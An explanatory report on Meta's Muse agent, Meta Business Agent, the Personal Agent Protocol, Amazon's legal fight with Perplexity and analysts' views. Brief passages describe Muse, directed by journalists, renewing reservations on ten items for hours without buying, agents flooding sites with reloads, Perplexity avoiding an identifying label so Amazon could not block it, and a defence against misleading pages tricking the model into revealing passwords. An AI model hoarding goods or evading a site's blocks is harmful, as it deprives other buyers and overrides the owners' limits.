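Meta (2026) announced Meta Enterprise Platform for larger companies on 28 September, and said that Chirantan "CJ" Desai would join to lead it as Chief Enterprise Platform Officer. Most of the platform's products already existed. Telecompaper listed the first ones as Meta Business Agent, Muse, a programming interface and Muse Code. The programming interface lets a company's own software send requests to Meta's AI. Muse Code writes and checks programs for software engineers. CIO Dive described the release of Muse Code's test version as a step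 in Meta's effort to attract spending by large companies.

Meta Business Agent is the part that matters for the network. Large firms can use it through a platform that connects to hundreds of other systems, including Zendesk, which companies use to manage customer complaints. With such a connection, an agent could find a customer's order, check the date and start a return itself, instead of only explaining how to return the parcel. The platform also lets companies set rules for the agent and measure how well it does.

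Meta's *Beyond chatbots* (2026), a brochure for executives, claims that 75% of business leaders have adopted AI agents but only 15% are seeing returns. The two figures have separate footnotes and may come from different surveys, so they don't prove that four in five adopters see no returns. Meta uses the gap to argue that firms need better agents, connected to more of their systems. The gap could equally mean that agents are less useful to companies than their sellers expected. A buyer would want to see results from similar firms before deciding between the two explanations.

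### Where the two sides already meet

Meta's British partners for Muse include Marks & Spencer, Ocado, Trainline and easyJet. At some partners, customers can link their accounts so that Muse can repeat a grocery order or look up a booking without searching through web pages. At others, Muse still has to navigate the website. GeekRadar warned that customers can't assume a well-known company on the partner list supports linked accounts. Muse can also pay through Link and Shop Pay, so it doesn't have to work out a new way to pay at each shop.

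Neither kind of link requires the business to have an agent. A linked account gives Muse access to records, but not to an agent that could suggest a different coat or offer a discount. Meta's launch texts for Muse and Meta Business Agent do not describe a conversation between the two, although both products work in WhatsApp.

Everywhere else, Muse has to use a website as a person would, if the business allows it. Amazon has blocked Muse from its marketplace. Resy, a restaurant booking service, has said it will delete the accounts of people who use automated agents.

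Websites designed for people can also go wrong when an agent uses them. The RealReal, which sells second-hand luxury goods, reserves an item for 20 minutes when a shopper puts it in the basket. Radar Digital's *Meta AI agent reserves luxury products for hours* (2026) reported that journalists at The Verge had Muse repeatedly renew the reservations on ten items. The agent kept all ten from other buyers for hours and bought none of them. The 20-minute limit had worked because few people would keep renewing a reservation for that long.

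## Where the network would run in Meta's apps and devices

To deal with one another, agents need a way to find each other, a channel for messages and enough information about their owners to act well. Their owners need a quick way to approve what the agents have agreed. Meta already has much of this in apps it built for people. It also makes devices that could speed up approvals, and on 1 December 2026 it began selling the first one it designed for Muse.

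### WhatsApp and Messenger

WhatsApp is the most natural place to link people's agents. To reach a friend's agent, Muse has to identify the friend, and WhatsApp users already have their friends' phone numbers and make plans with them in group chats. On the October earnings call, which 东方财富网 translated, Zuckerberg said that WhatsApp message volume had reached a record and that the app was becoming an important place for AI agents to run.

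Today Muse talks with its owner on WhatsApp, and Meta Business Agent talks with a company's customers. To build the network there, Meta would have to let agents message each other, and it would need rules for group chats. If one of four friends added a Muse to their group chat, it could read the other three's messages, which they might not want.

Meta has a large base for the business half of the network. People have more than one billion active threads with businesses every day on WhatsApp, Messenger and Instagram, according to WhatsApp Business, Meta's service for companies. These threads are not necessarily sales, since a customer may only be asking about a late parcel. But companies do pay to use this channel, and WhatsApp's paid messages and subscriptions brought in most of the $1.1 billion that Meta's apps earned from sources other than advertising in the third quarter. That total was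 59% higher than a year earlier.

A shared inbox would also let businesses join gradually. If Muse could write to a hair salon on WhatsApp, an employee could answer it as they answer customers now. The salon could add an agent later, once it received enough of these messages to justify the cost.

Messenger has a smaller part. Businesses can use Meta's agent there, but Meta launched Muse without a Messenger version. Someone who messages a shop there may get a reply from the shop's agent, but has to open another app to reach their own.

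### Instagram and Facebook

Instagram and Facebook would mostly supply information. Social Media Today reported that Muse connects to its owner's profiles on both for context. If someone saves videos of small flats with built-in shelves, Muse could use them as a hint about which bookcase to look for, even if the person has never described their taste. Many sellers also have pages and product catalogues on the two services. Meta Business Agent already recommends items from a firm's catalogue, so a seller's agent could one day recommend a suitable bookcase directly to a customer's Muse.

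But a person's viewing habits are a weak guide to what they need done. Zuckerberg credited video for the record use of Facebook and Instagram, but someone who watches sailing videos every night may not want a boat. For most errands, Muse needs flight times, receipts and appointments, which people usually keep in their email and calendars. Zuckerberg said connecting these was among the most common uses of Muse after shopping. Many people use Google or Microsoft for email and calendars, so Muse gets some of its most useful context from Meta's rivals.

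Social Media Today expected the need for so much personal information to become a major point of contention. Meta can start with what people have already shared on its apps, but it has to persuade them again to trust it with each outside account.

### How Muse differs from Meta AI

Meta had an assistant, Meta AI, before it released Muse, and it still offers both. eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, lists Facebook, WhatsApp, Messenger and Instagram among the apps that include Meta AI. In WhatsApp, users can ask Meta AI a question or have it generate an image from the same search bar they use to find old messages. They can mute chats with Meta AI but cannot turn it off.

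| | Meta AI | Muse |
|---|---|---|
| How people get it | It appears in Meta's apps | Adults choose to set it up |
| Main purpose | Answering questions and making images | Carrying out tasks |
| After it replies | Waits for the next request | Can keep working on its own virtual computer |
| Model | Muse Spark | Muse Spark at launch |
| On smart glasses | The existing assistant | Promised for November 2026 |

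Meta AI, the older assistant, reaches more people than Muse, but a network needs agents with permission to act while their owners are busy, and people have given that permission to Muse. Meta could use Meta AI to find new Muse users. When someone asks Meta AI for a hotel in Lisbon, for example, it could offer to set up a Muse to book one. Zuckerberg said the time each person spends with Meta AI had doubled since April, when Meta began releasing its new models, so Meta would have more chances to make such offers.

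But the cost of running Muse would keep Meta from converting everyone at once. Meta AI's popularity is also a poor guide to how many people would accept the offer, since its users didn't have to choose it or connect it to their email.

### Smart glasses

Meta seems most ready to replace one assistant with the other on its glasses, which let people talk to an assistant without taking out a phone. In June, Meta (2026) and the eyewear company EssilorLuxottica launched Meta-branded glasses with a version of Meta AI that runs on Muse Spark. That version also reached Ray-Ban Meta and Oakley Meta glasses in the United States and Canada.

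In the September interview that 龙 translated, Zuckerberg explained how Muse would change the glasses. At present, a person asks something, gets one reply, and the exchange ends. With Muse, someone who remembers a dentist's appointment while walking to work could ask the agent to move it. The agent would contact the dentist from its virtual computer and report back later. Owners could also choose their own wake word instead of saying "Hey Meta".

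*Meta is working on making Muse its smart glasses assistant* (Siddiqui, 2026), published on the day of Meta's Connect conference, reported that Meta was testing a setting that makes Muse the default assistant on the glasses. Jane Manchun Wong, who is known for finding unreleased features in apps, found the setting. Meta was also developing features including spoken directions and a link to the fitness service Strava. It was working on its own wallet for Muse too, which could reduce its dependence on Stripe and Shopify for payments.

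Zuckerberg told investors on 21 October that Muse would come to the glasses in November, but in September he had described Meta's audio-only glasses as already having Muse. The discrepancy may arise because "Muse" can mean either a model or an agent. Glasses with Meta AI already use a Muse model but don't give their owner a Muse agent. It is unclear whether Muse arrived on the glasses on time.

The audio-only glasses also show that making glasses more acceptable can leave Muse with less context. They have no camera and weigh 43 grams, compared with 51.5 to 53.8 grams for the models that have one. Gangwar (2026) called cameras on people's temples a "privacy nightmare" in *Meta's newest smart glasses ditch the camera to avoid the 'pervert-glasses' tag*. But without a camera, Muse can't read a menu or see which part the wearer is holding. Zuckerberg's favourite use, coaching during martial arts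 training, would not work on these glasses alone.

Glasses would help the network mainly by letting owners answer sooner. Suppose four agents agree within a minute on dinner at 7pm on Thursday, but confirming the plan takes three hours because one owner doesn't look at their phone. If that owner could hear the proposal and say yes while walking, it might take a few minutes, even if the agents were no better.

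### Muse Charm

Muse Charm is a small device for talking to Muse without a phone. Gizchina's *Meta Muse Charm Is Here* (2026) compared it to a digital keychain. It has a touchscreen, two cameras and a fingerprint sensor, and one press starts a conversation. Meta prices it at $299, including 12 months of mobile data from the American network Verizon. Meta promises up to 24 hours of battery life.

Meta put the Muse Charm on sale on 1 December, but buyers have to order it by asking their Muse, according to Bell (2026) in *Meta's Muse Charm is on sale now for $299*. Park (2026) noted in *Meta Muse Charm* that only adults in the United States can buy it and that Meta's page gave no shipping date. The technology site MacRumors expected a launch on 3 December, and Gizchina reported the next day that Meta had launched it.

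Selling the Charm this way demonstrates what Muse can do, but it limits how much the device can help the network, because every buyer already has a Muse. At first, the Charm can only make existing users more active. It still needs a phone for setup, and after the free year owners have to pay for mobile data at a price Meta has not announced.

Mark Gurman, a journalist at Bloomberg, used a Charm for a week and, according to Park's summary, got good results with errands. He ordered food, booked a haircut, dealt with email and posted a story on Instagram. Gurman called the Charm "version zero of something bigger", but it could not make calls and needed a strong connection, and he thought it added little to the Muse app for smartwatches. Someone who already owns a watch that runs Muse therefore has little reason to spend $299 on a Charm.

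### Virtual reality and Reality Labs

Meta plans to build Muse into the system software of its virtual reality (VR) products, which replace what a person sees with a computer-generated scene. Giret (2026) reported in *Meta Announces Ray-Ban Meta Audio and New VR Glasses* that Meta presented its new Meta VR Glasses at Connect. The glasses weigh 100 grams, and a separate unit attached by a cable does most of the computing. According to *Meta Bets Its Future on Muse as Zuckerberg Pitches Personal Superintelligence* (2026), they weigh about a sixth as much as Apple's Vision Pro and cost about a third as much.

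The VR glasses matter least to the network. Their battery is supposed to last three hours, and few people would put them on for a small task like approving a haircut appointment. Zuckerberg hopes VR will eventually lead to holograms that mix with the real world, but Meta now plans to release new VR hardware only after a major technical breakthrough.

Zuckerberg told investors that personal superintelligence is now the central task of Reality Labs, the Meta division that makes all these devices. At Connect he admitted that he had expected VR to reach a mass market before AI did. He now thinks AI "will be much bigger and more important", and said Meta had moved its focus to devices for AI.

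The division's results help explain the change. Its revenue fell 6% to $443 million in the third quarter as sales of Quest headsets declined, although revenue from smart glasses grew strongly. Zuckerberg expects its operating loss to narrow to about $15 billion in 2027, equal to the full price of about 50 million Muse Charms. Reality Labs has lost more than $85 billion since 2021, or roughly $15 billion a year, so the 2027 loss would still be about average.

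Zuckerberg wants to sell many devices without making large profits on them, and to earn money from the software, including Muse subscriptions. The case for the glasses therefore depends on an agent that was less than two months old when he described the plan. Michael Parekh, who writes a newsletter about AI, was more cautious. In *AI* (2026), he called Muse the real story of Connect but described most of what Meta showed there as "Science Projects" for early adopters.

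### How much Meta's reach is worth

Meta's best argument is that it can offer Muse to people where they already talk to friends and shops. A start-up has to persuade people to install a new app, then persuade their friends to do the same. The 10 million people who had set up Muse by October amount to about 0.3% of the 3.64 billion who use Meta's apps each day. Meta had opened Muse only in North America by then, so the figure is a poor measure of demand elsewhere, but it shows how much Muse could grow without Meta's apps gaining new users.

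A large user base helps a company get people to try a product, but it may not keep them using it. Meta's apps had billions of users while Reality Labs lost its $85 billion, but VR did not become a mass-market product. Threads did much better with the same user base. People could join Threads in a minute with an existing account, whereas VR required an expensive headset and a reason to wear it. Muse is free and as easy to start as Threads, but it becomes most useful only after people connect their email, calendar and payment details. Meta should find it much harder to get people to connect these than to get them to try Muse.

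Meta also depends on Apple and Google, which make the operating systems of nearly all smartphones and offer competing assistants. They decide what other companies' apps may do on a phone, and they can give their own assistants a dedicated button or access to what is on the screen. Running Muse in the cloud avoids only part of this problem, as the BBC editor's experience with train tickets showed. Glasses and the Charm could eventually let people leave their phones at home, but Gurman's week with the Charm suggests that this won't happen soon.

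How serious this is depends on the task. An assistant with access to the phone's apps, email and calendar has to ask the user for less than Muse does when buying a ticket or changing a booking. But Meta has an advantage in arranging a dinner among friends, because WhatsApp works on both iPhones and Android phones and the friends may already have a group there. Meta is therefore best placed to connect people's agents with each other, though these connections will probably take longer to become useful than connections with businesses.

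## Why retailers and rival platforms may refuse, and the standard meant to win them over

Meta can link people's agents inside its own apps, but it can link them to a shop only if the shop cooperates. Amazon has blocked Muse from its marketplace, and the booking service Resy has threatened to delete the accounts of people who use agents. Meta hopes to win such companies over with the Personal Agent Protocol, a common set of rules for how a personal agent identifies itself to a business and what it may do there. Meta developed the protocol with Sierra, which makes customer-service agents for companies, and the two released version 1.0 on 13 November 2026.

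### What a shop loses to an agent

When someone looks for a coat on a retailer's website, the retailer learns which coats they viewed and which they rejected. It can also show them a scarf beside the coat, and brands may pay it to appear at the top of the search results. When Muse searches for them, the retailer sees a visitor that opens a few pages, checks a price and leaves, and the person never sees the scarf or the adverts.

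Neely (2026), in *Sierra Personal Agent Protocol*, argues that a shop can lose profit when customers buy through agents, even if it pays no one a fee. If agents compare offers from many shops within seconds, a familiar name and a loyalty scheme count for less. The shop risks becoming a "fulfilment endpoint" that packs the parcel while the agent keeps the relationship with the customer. It may also come to depend on the company that owns the agent. A shop can turn down worse terms from Meta if 5% of its orders come through Muse, but probably not if half of them do.

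Retailers that sell advertising have more to lose from agents. Amazon complained in a lawsuit that agents bypass adverts and sponsored search results, RetailWire reported. Its advertisers pay only for views by people, so Amazon also has to build systems that detect agents and exclude their views. SiliconANGLE (2025) suggested that Amazon's real concern might be the tens of billions of dollars in advertising revenue it could lose.

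A shop would do better to refuse agents if few enough customers would leave as a result. Suppose it makes a profit of $20 on each customer who uses its website, with $14 coming from the item they wanted and $6 from extras and adverts, but only the $14 on a customer who sends an agent. If 100 customers switch to agents and the shop accepts them, its profit from that group falls from $2,000 to $1,400. If the shop blocks agents, some of the 100 will go back to shopping for themselves and the others will buy elsewhere. Blocking is more profitable as long as fewer than 30 leave, because 70 customers at $20 each also bring in $1,400. If Meta took $4 of each $14 as a transaction fee, accepting agents would bring in only $1,000, so the shop could lose up to half of the group before blocking became less profitable.

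Agents also bring new customers, who are worth $14 each. For a little-known candle shop, 43 new customers would make up for 100 existing ones who switch to agents. Amazon has far fewer new customers to gain, and if it refused agents, many of its existing customers would probably do their own shopping there rather than leave. Accepting agents can therefore make sense for the candle shop but not for Amazon.

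Website owners also have practical worries. *Meta discusses protocols for agentic commerce* (Hutchinson, 2026) gives the example of a new product going on sale. Unlike a person, an agent can reload the page 500 times a minute to be first. A thousand such agents would load it half a million times a minute, which could crash the site for everyone.

### Amazon's block

Amazon's policy of restricting other companies' bots predates Muse. Modern Retail (2025) reported in November that Amazon had taken steps to keep out automated visitors from Meta, Google, Perplexity and others, and had also begun to block the agent that ChatGPT uses to fetch live information. Scot Wingo, whose company helps retailers prepare for AI shopping, told the publication that Amazon wants to be "the front door" and would probably fight for that position for quite a while.

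Amazon has explained its objections in most detail in a dispute with Perplexity, an AI company whose Comet browser includes an assistant that can shop for its user. Amazon said such agents make shopping and service worse for its customers. It also wants agents to identify themselves. According to Digital Watch's *Perplexity’s Comet hits Amazon’s policy wall*, Amazon compared them to delivery and travel intermediaries, which say whom they work for. Perplexity replied that an agent has the same permissions as its user, and that Amazon wanted to remove a competitor to its own shopping assistant.

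Amazon's conduct gives some support to that reply. Bloomberg Government's *Amazon AI Tool Offers Merchants’ Products Without Their Consent* (2026) describes how Sarah Burzio, who runs a stationery business and doesn't sell on Amazon, received a flurry of orders from strange email addresses around Christmas 2025. Burzio found that Amazon had copied the shop's listings and was buying the goods for its own customers. Retail Media Breakfast Club's *Amazon Wants Your Store Open* pointed out that Amazon treated a customer's permission as enough when the agent was its own. The podcast added that Amazon credits its own assistant with close to $12 billion in extra sales.

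Amazon's stated reasons could be true even if it also has a commercial motive. Burzio was glad of the new customers at first, but then people complained because Amazon's AI tool had not always copied the listings correctly. When an agent gets a product wrong, the customer may blame the shop.

Amazon has also worked with outside AI companies on shopping. In April 2026, it and Meta joined the technical council of a shopping standard led by Google, according to Shopifreaks' *Shopify opens Universal Commerce Protocol with Catalog access to every developer* (2026). Amazon had formed a partnership with OpenAI in February. Forrester's *Power Couple OpenAI + Amazon May Have Just Won Consumer Agentic Commerce* speculated that OpenAI's checkout feature might become a button for buying from Amazon. Amazon may therefore be willing to accept an outside agent on its own terms, and its block on Muse could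 be a bargaining position.

### What US courts have decided

Amazon's case against Perplexity is the main American test of whether an agent may enter a site against its owner's wishes. SiliconANGLE reported that Perplexity had once agreed to keep its agents out of Amazon, but began sending them again with its Comet browser. Perplexity also declined to send a label that would have let Amazon recognise and block Comet's assistant, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026). In November 2025 Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law.

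Amazon won the first round on 9 March 2026, when Judge Maxine Chesney found "strong evidence" that Perplexity had broken both laws and barred its agents from Amazon's systems, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026). Chesney relied on a precedent that Meta had won when it was still called Facebook. In that case, the Ninth Circuit appeals court ruled that a company called Power Ventures had broken the hacking law because it kept entering Facebook, with its users' permission, after Facebook told it in writing to stop.

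The same appeals court sided with Perplexity, suspending Chesney's order during the appeal and throwing it out on 4 August. The judges reasoned that when a customer gives the assistant a task on Amazon, it is "the user who 'accessed' Amazon's computers", as quoted in Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). According to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026), no federal appeals court had ruled on such agents under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act before. Civil liberties groups, including the Knight First Amendment Institute and the ACLU, had urged the judges to reject Amazon's broad reading of the law.

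The case isn't over. McCarthy (2026) explained in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* that the judges decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win under the two hacking laws, and sent the case back to the lower court. A shop in the western states where the Ninth Circuit's rulings apply will now find it harder to sue an AI company for hacking. But the ruling doesn't oblige any shop to let an agent in, so Amazon can still try to detect Muse and turn it away.

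Meta may also have a weaker defence than Perplexity. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026) quotes the judges' description of Comet, whose assistant takes screenshots on the user's computer and receives instructions from Perplexity's servers. Muse's browser runs in Meta's cloud, so Meta's computer contacts Amazon. Muse can also check a site while its owner is asleep. A court could still treat the owner as the visitor, because Muse is carrying out the owner's request, but Amazon would have a stronger case than it had against Perplexity.

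If the user counts as the visitor, a site that objects to agents has a reason to act against the user, as Resy has threatened to do. Resy has little to gain from agents, because a popular restaurant will fill its tables on Friday evening anyway. Agents would only change who gets the tables, and diners who book by hand would usually lose to software that checks for cancellations all day. Axios reported that other services are preparing for floods of agents seeking tickets and scarce goods. A person who sends Muse to such a site risks losing their account, whatever the courts decide about Meta.

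### How the Personal Agent Protocol came about

Sierra and Meta announced the protocol on 6 October 2026 and nicknamed it Poppy. PYMNTS's *Meta and Sierra Build Standard for How Personal Agents Interact With Businesses* (2026) listed the other companies involved as Genesys, Instinct, Rocket, Shopify, Stripe and Walmart. Instinct makes a personal agent that competes with Muse. Sierra co-founder Bret Taylor used to be Facebook's chief technology officer and now sits on OpenAI's board, according to Sierra's company page *Bret Taylor*.

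A draft of the Personal Agent Protocol came out on 9 October, along with the names of 35 more partners. Version 1.0 followed five weeks later, when there were more than 100 partners, according to PyTorchKR's detailed Korean account, *Personal Agent Protocol 1.0 공개* (2026) ("Personal Agent Protocol 1.0 released"). Partner companies don't necessarily let agents in yet.

According to the protocol's official site, Personal Agent Protocol, either a company now blocks an agent, or the agent signs in with its owner's password and can do anything the owner can. The protocol adds levels of access between these two. For example, a hotel could let any agent search for rooms, show a reservation only after the guest has signed in, and require the guest's approval before the agent books.

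### The protocol step by step

Muse starts by looking for a small file at a fixed address on the company's website. The file lists the company's name, the kinds of permission an agent can request and the ways an agent can reach the company. Those ways can include ordinary web pages, a programming interface or the company's own agent. A company can start with whichever it already has and add others later.

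Next, the agent has to identify itself, which is currently a problem for shops. When Muse launched, Rijo (2026) pointed out in *Meta puts an AI agent that buys things inside WhatsApp, US only* that shops could not tell a buyer using Muse from any other bot, so a shop that blocks bots may turn away a customer who is ready to buy. Under the October draft, each agent signs its requests with a secret digital key, and the company checks the signature. *Personal Agent Protocol 0.11* (Charles, 2026) describes software that implements this. The agent has to produce a new proof for each request, so a thief who copied its temporary pass could not use the pass without the key.

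The agent also gives each company a different identification number for the same person, so a coat shop and an airline can't compare numbers to find out that they share a customer. They could still match a name or address if the person gives both the same one.

An agent can check stock or ask about returns without signing in, but its user must consent to any task that involves their account. Normally the user signs in on the company's page and chooses what the agent may do, much as people now let an app use part of their Google account. If the company allows it, the agent can sign in for them instead. In either case, Charles's software keeps passwords away from the AI model, so a misleading web page can't trick the model into revealing them.

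The October draft had only two levels of access, to view an account or to change it. Version 1.0 lets companies be more specific. In an example that PyTorchKR reproduces, a shop offers separate permissions to see orders, to return or exchange items, and to see and change saved addresses. The shop also warns the agent when an action can't be undone. The company enforces the permissions on its own computers, which gives the person a second safeguard besides Sentinel, Meta's program for checking what Muse sends. If a person has allowed Muse only to see orders, Muse could not cancel one even if it got past Sentinel.

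Payment is the least finished part of the standard. The draft left it out, and version 1.0 relies on an optional shopping extension that Shopify helped write. The draft does have an extension for approvals, in which the company proposes a numbered version of an action, the person approves that exact version, and the agent confirms it. If the price then rises by $5, the company has to propose a new version for the person to approve.

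But the developers have not yet added signed approvals, or payments tied to an approval. Until they do, a shop has to trust the agent's report that its owner agreed. Google designed a separate standard for this problem, the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2). According to its site, today's payment systems assume a human buyer and have no secure way to check an agent's authority to pay, so it is unclear who is liable when something goes wrong.

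The protocol records everything an agent does on one visit as a single session, whether it uses the company's website, its programming interface or its agent. The company can see, for example, that the agent that asked about returns on Monday placed an order later in the same session. It can use this record to study its customers and investigate complaints. A signed approval would be much better evidence in a dispute over whether the owner approved the order, so the lack of one affects records as well as payment. Neely also pointed out that rules about who may enter don't settle who is responsible when an agent makes a mistake.

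### A $200 purchase between two agents

Zuckerberg said in October that the average purchase through Muse is over $200, so the $200 coat is a typical case. Suppose the shop now has an agent of its own. The purchase could go like this:

1. Muse reads the shop's file and finds the address of the shop's agent.
2. Without signing in, it asks for a waterproof coat in medium, with no wool, that can arrive within ten days.
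3. The shop's agent offers one for $189 plus $11 for delivery. It adds that members of its loyalty scheme get free delivery, and suggests a $25 hat.
4. The owner is a member, so Muse asks whether they want to sign in. They do so on the shop's page and let Muse see their past orders, which confirm that a medium fits.
5. The shop's agent proposes a final order: one coat, medium, $189, with a delivery date. The owner approves this version.
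6. Muse pays through a service such as Shop Pay and the shop confirms the order.
7. If the coat doesn't fit, Muse asks for a further permission, to return items, and arranges the return with the same agent.

The owner saves $11, and Muse avoids opening dozens of pages. The shop has sold a coat to a member of its loyalty scheme and had a chance to sell a hat. It has also learned that the customer dislikes wool, which few people would think to tell a website. So the protocol gives the shop some of what it would otherwise lose if Muse only read its pages.

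The protocol doesn't give shops back everything they lose. Muse doesn't have to mention the hat, and it can ask ten other shops for a coat at the same time. The protocol also doesn't create a place for adverts that a person will see. The shop has a record of only its own part of the search, while Meta may be able to learn from searches across many shops. Neely warned that whoever sees sessions at many businesses learns about demand in a way that no single business can.

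The price also depends on what Muse reveals. If Muse starts by telling the shop's agent that its owner will spend $200, the shop has little reason to mention free delivery. People can browse a website without revealing their budget, and a careful agent would also keep its owner's budget private.

Meta has turned the protocol on for everyone who uses Muse, which now looks for the file on every site it visits. 葉 (2026) reported in *個人代理協議Poppy 1.0登場 Shopify與銀行巨頭搶先支援AI串接* that Shopify publishes the file for all its merchants, so shops in more than 175 countries have one without doing anything. But when PyTorchKR checked three Shopify shops on 17 November, their files still used version 0.4, so an agent built only for version 1.0 could not have used them.

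The first companies to use the protocol offer narrower services than the coat purchase. Mercury, a financial technology company, lets agents check balances, sort spending and request transfers, which then go through the account's usual approval rules. Turkish Airlines lets them look up fares and bookings, but is still developing a way to complete a purchase without leaving the conversation. Sierra also named the lender Synchrony, which PyTorchKR thinks is only exploring the idea. Mercury has little to fear from agents, since a customer checking a balance isn't comparing banks.

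### How it compares with the other standards

Several groups of companies have written rules for agents. poppy.md's *Poppy vs MCP, A2A, UCP, ACP, TAP* (2026) shows that most of these rules cover different parts of a purchase.

| Standard | Main backers | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Personal Agent Protocol | Meta, Sierra | A person's permission for an agent to act at a company |
| Agentic Commerce Protocol | OpenAI, Stripe | Checkout and payment inside an AI system |
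| Universal Commerce Protocol | Google, Shopify | Finding products, checkout and service after the sale |
| Trusted Agent Protocol | Visa, Cloudflare | Proof of an agent's identity with each request |
| Personal Agent Consent & Trust Protocol | Decagon, Instinct | An agent's identity and its customer's authority |

OpenAI's standard mainly covers payment. Someone who finds a coat in a chat can buy it there, and the shop receives a payment token instead of the card number. Google's standard covers more of the purchase. A shop and an agent each list the features they support, such as discounts or a certain digital wallet, and then use the ones they share. Shopify's *AI commerce at scale* (2026) announced Google's standard in January, nine months before Meta's, so a shop could sell through Google's search and its Gemini app.

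Neither standard has the same main purpose as Meta's, and a shop can use several together. Shopify's extension connects the Personal Agent Protocol to Google's standard, so an agent could get permission through the first and check out through the second. Muse was already using Google's standard at launch. Rijo reported that an analysis of Muse's code had found three ways to check out, one of which sends Shopify orders through that standard.

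The closest competitors are the two standards that deal with identity and consent. Some companies support both sides. Stripe and Shopify were already using Visa's standard when they joined Meta's, according to *Sierra announces Personal Agent Protocol, an open standard for personal AI agents* (Dina, 2026). Instinct helped to launch Meta's standard and a direct rival on the same day. Companies seem to be joining any standard that might succeed, since joining takes little effort, so a long list of partners is weak evidence that a standard will win.

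OpenAI and Visa joined Meta's standard as partners on 9 October. Two days later, poppy.md's *Poppy (Personal Agent Protocol)* (2026), an independent tracker, found that Anthropic, Google and Amazon were not on the partner lists. Google's absence may matter less than Amazon's, because shops can combine Google's standard with Meta's. Amazon's marketplace is closed to Muse, and only Amazon can open it.

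Anyone may use the protocol for free under an open-source licence. But the licence doesn't settle who decides what goes into the next version, and Neely advises businesses to find this out before they depend on the protocol. They should also ask who sets the default permissions, because most customers will accept whatever an agent recommends.

### Will businesses join?

Susan Li, Meta's finance chief, told investors on 21 October that adoption "will likely be uneven". She acknowledged that some businesses are wary of giving up their relationships with customers, but she expects more to join once agents have shown they can operate safely.

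Li is probably right that acceptance will be uneven, since the candle shop and Amazon have opposite interests. Her argument that safety will change retailers' minds is less convincing. Safer agents would address complaints about overloaded sites, wrong orders and agents that hide what they are, but even a perfectly safe agent skips adverts, so shops that sell advertising would still lose income. In the earlier calculation, Amazon would accept agents only when enough customers were ready to leave, so the popularity of agents would matter more to it than their safety record.

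Amazon is therefore a good test of Li's view. The protocol gives Amazon what it publicly asked for, an agent that identifies itself and respects Amazon's limits. If Amazon admits Muse after a year or so with few serious mistakes, safety was probably a large part of the problem. If Amazon still blocks Muse even though it identifies itself and behaves well, while admitting a partner's agent, the reason is commercial and Li's expectation is wrong for the largest platforms.

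The number of businesses that publish the file will be a poor measure, because Shopify did it for all its merchants at once. A better measure would be the share of Muse's purchases that go through a company's agent or programming interface rather than through web pages, which Meta could work out from its own records. If that share passed half by the end of 2027, Li's prediction that agents will stop browsing like people would look sound. It would also help to know how many companies let agents change things as well as look at them, and how many withdraw once Meta starts charging a transaction fee.

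Li could also be wrong if Muse gets so good at using websites that it doesn't need shops to adopt a standard. Shops would then have to either offer agents a better route or try to block them. Many would probably offer the route, since they could at least see who is visiting.

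## What investors and analysts made of the plan, and whether it can pay

When Meta presented the network to investors on 21 October 2026, it also reported that quarterly revenue had grown 26% to $64.6 billion. The share price rose that evening. Most analysts who commented liked what they heard about Muse, but they barely changed their forecasts of Meta's earnings. Meta has not said what it will charge businesses or what one agent costs to run, so nobody outside the company can work out whether Muse will make a profit.

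### The share price and the analysts' targets

Meta's shares closed at $697.52 before the results came out. They had gained 5.7% since the start of the year, according to Veiga (2026) in *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates*. Gerut (2026) reported in *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* that the shares had risen more than 5% in after-hours trading. A little later, MarketWatch's *Meta's stock rises as investors glimpse an opportunity* (2026) reported that an early gain of over 4% had settled at 2%.

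Muse was only one possible reason for the rise. Revenue was about $1.3 billion higher than analysts had expected, and capital spending, which goes on lasting assets such as data centres, was about $6 billion lower. The shares rose even though, hours before the results, a New Mexico judge had ordered Meta to pay $25 billion in a privacy case. Meta plans to appeal. A month earlier, The Bull's *Meta Shares Pull Back, Despite Wave of Price Target Hikes* (2026) reported that analysts had raised their expectations because of Muse but the shares had slipped.

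An analyst's price target is the price they expect a share to reach, usually within a year. 金融界's *Meta(META.US)AI商业化前景获华尔街看好* (2026) ("Wall Street likes the prospects of Meta's AI business") summarised the views of Bernstein and Morgan Stanley. 中金在线's *大行评级｜小摩：上调Meta目标价至940美元，预期Muse将更早推进变现* (2026) ("JPMorgan raises Meta target to $940, expects Muse to earn money sooner") covered JPMorgan's. The research firm Morningstar estimates what a share is worth today, and Khan's *Meta Earnings* (2026) gave its estimate for Meta.

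| Firm and analyst | Before the results | After the results | Above the 21 October closing price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morgan Stanley (Brian Nowak) | $820 | $820 | 18% |
| Bernstein (Mark Shmulik) | $800 | $850 | 22% |
| Morningstar (Malik Ahmed Khan) | $850 | $850 | 22% |
| JPMorgan | $920 | $940 | 35% |
| Pivotal Research (Jeffrey Wlodarczak) | $930 | $960 | 38% |

Bernstein raised its price target by 6% but its forecast of Meta's 2027 earnings per share by only 1.3%, from $33.21 to $33.64. Most of the increase therefore comes from valuing those earnings more highly, which makes sense if Bernstein expects profits to grow faster after 2027. Morgan Stanley raised its revenue forecasts for 2027 and 2028 by about 1% and kept its price target unchanged. It also gave an optimistic case of $1,000 a share, in which Muse gains users faster than expected or Meta earns more from business agents and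 subscriptions.

Wlodarczak made his largest increase on 13 October, when he raised his price target for Meta from $790 to $930, as 中金在线's *Pivotal上调Meta(META.US)目标价至930美元* (2026) ("Pivotal raises Meta target to $930") reported. He cited strong early use of Muse eight days before Meta published its usage figures, and added only another $30 after seeing them.

Khan left Muse's future income out of the calculation. Morningstar's model values Meta's shares at $850 without counting transaction fees, AI subscriptions or revenue from the company's services for large companies. On this view, the advertising business alone justifies buying the shares, and any money from agents is a bonus of unknown size. David Wagner, a portfolio manager at Aptus Capital Advisors, was optimistic for a similar reason, telling MarketWatch that revenue growth proved spending on AI was already improving Meta's existing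 business.

### What the doubters asked

None of the five firms in the table recommended selling the shares, so the doubts come mostly from people who like the company. Any doubts JPMorgan and Morgan Stanley express deserve attention because both banks earn fees when companies sell new shares, which Meta may soon do.

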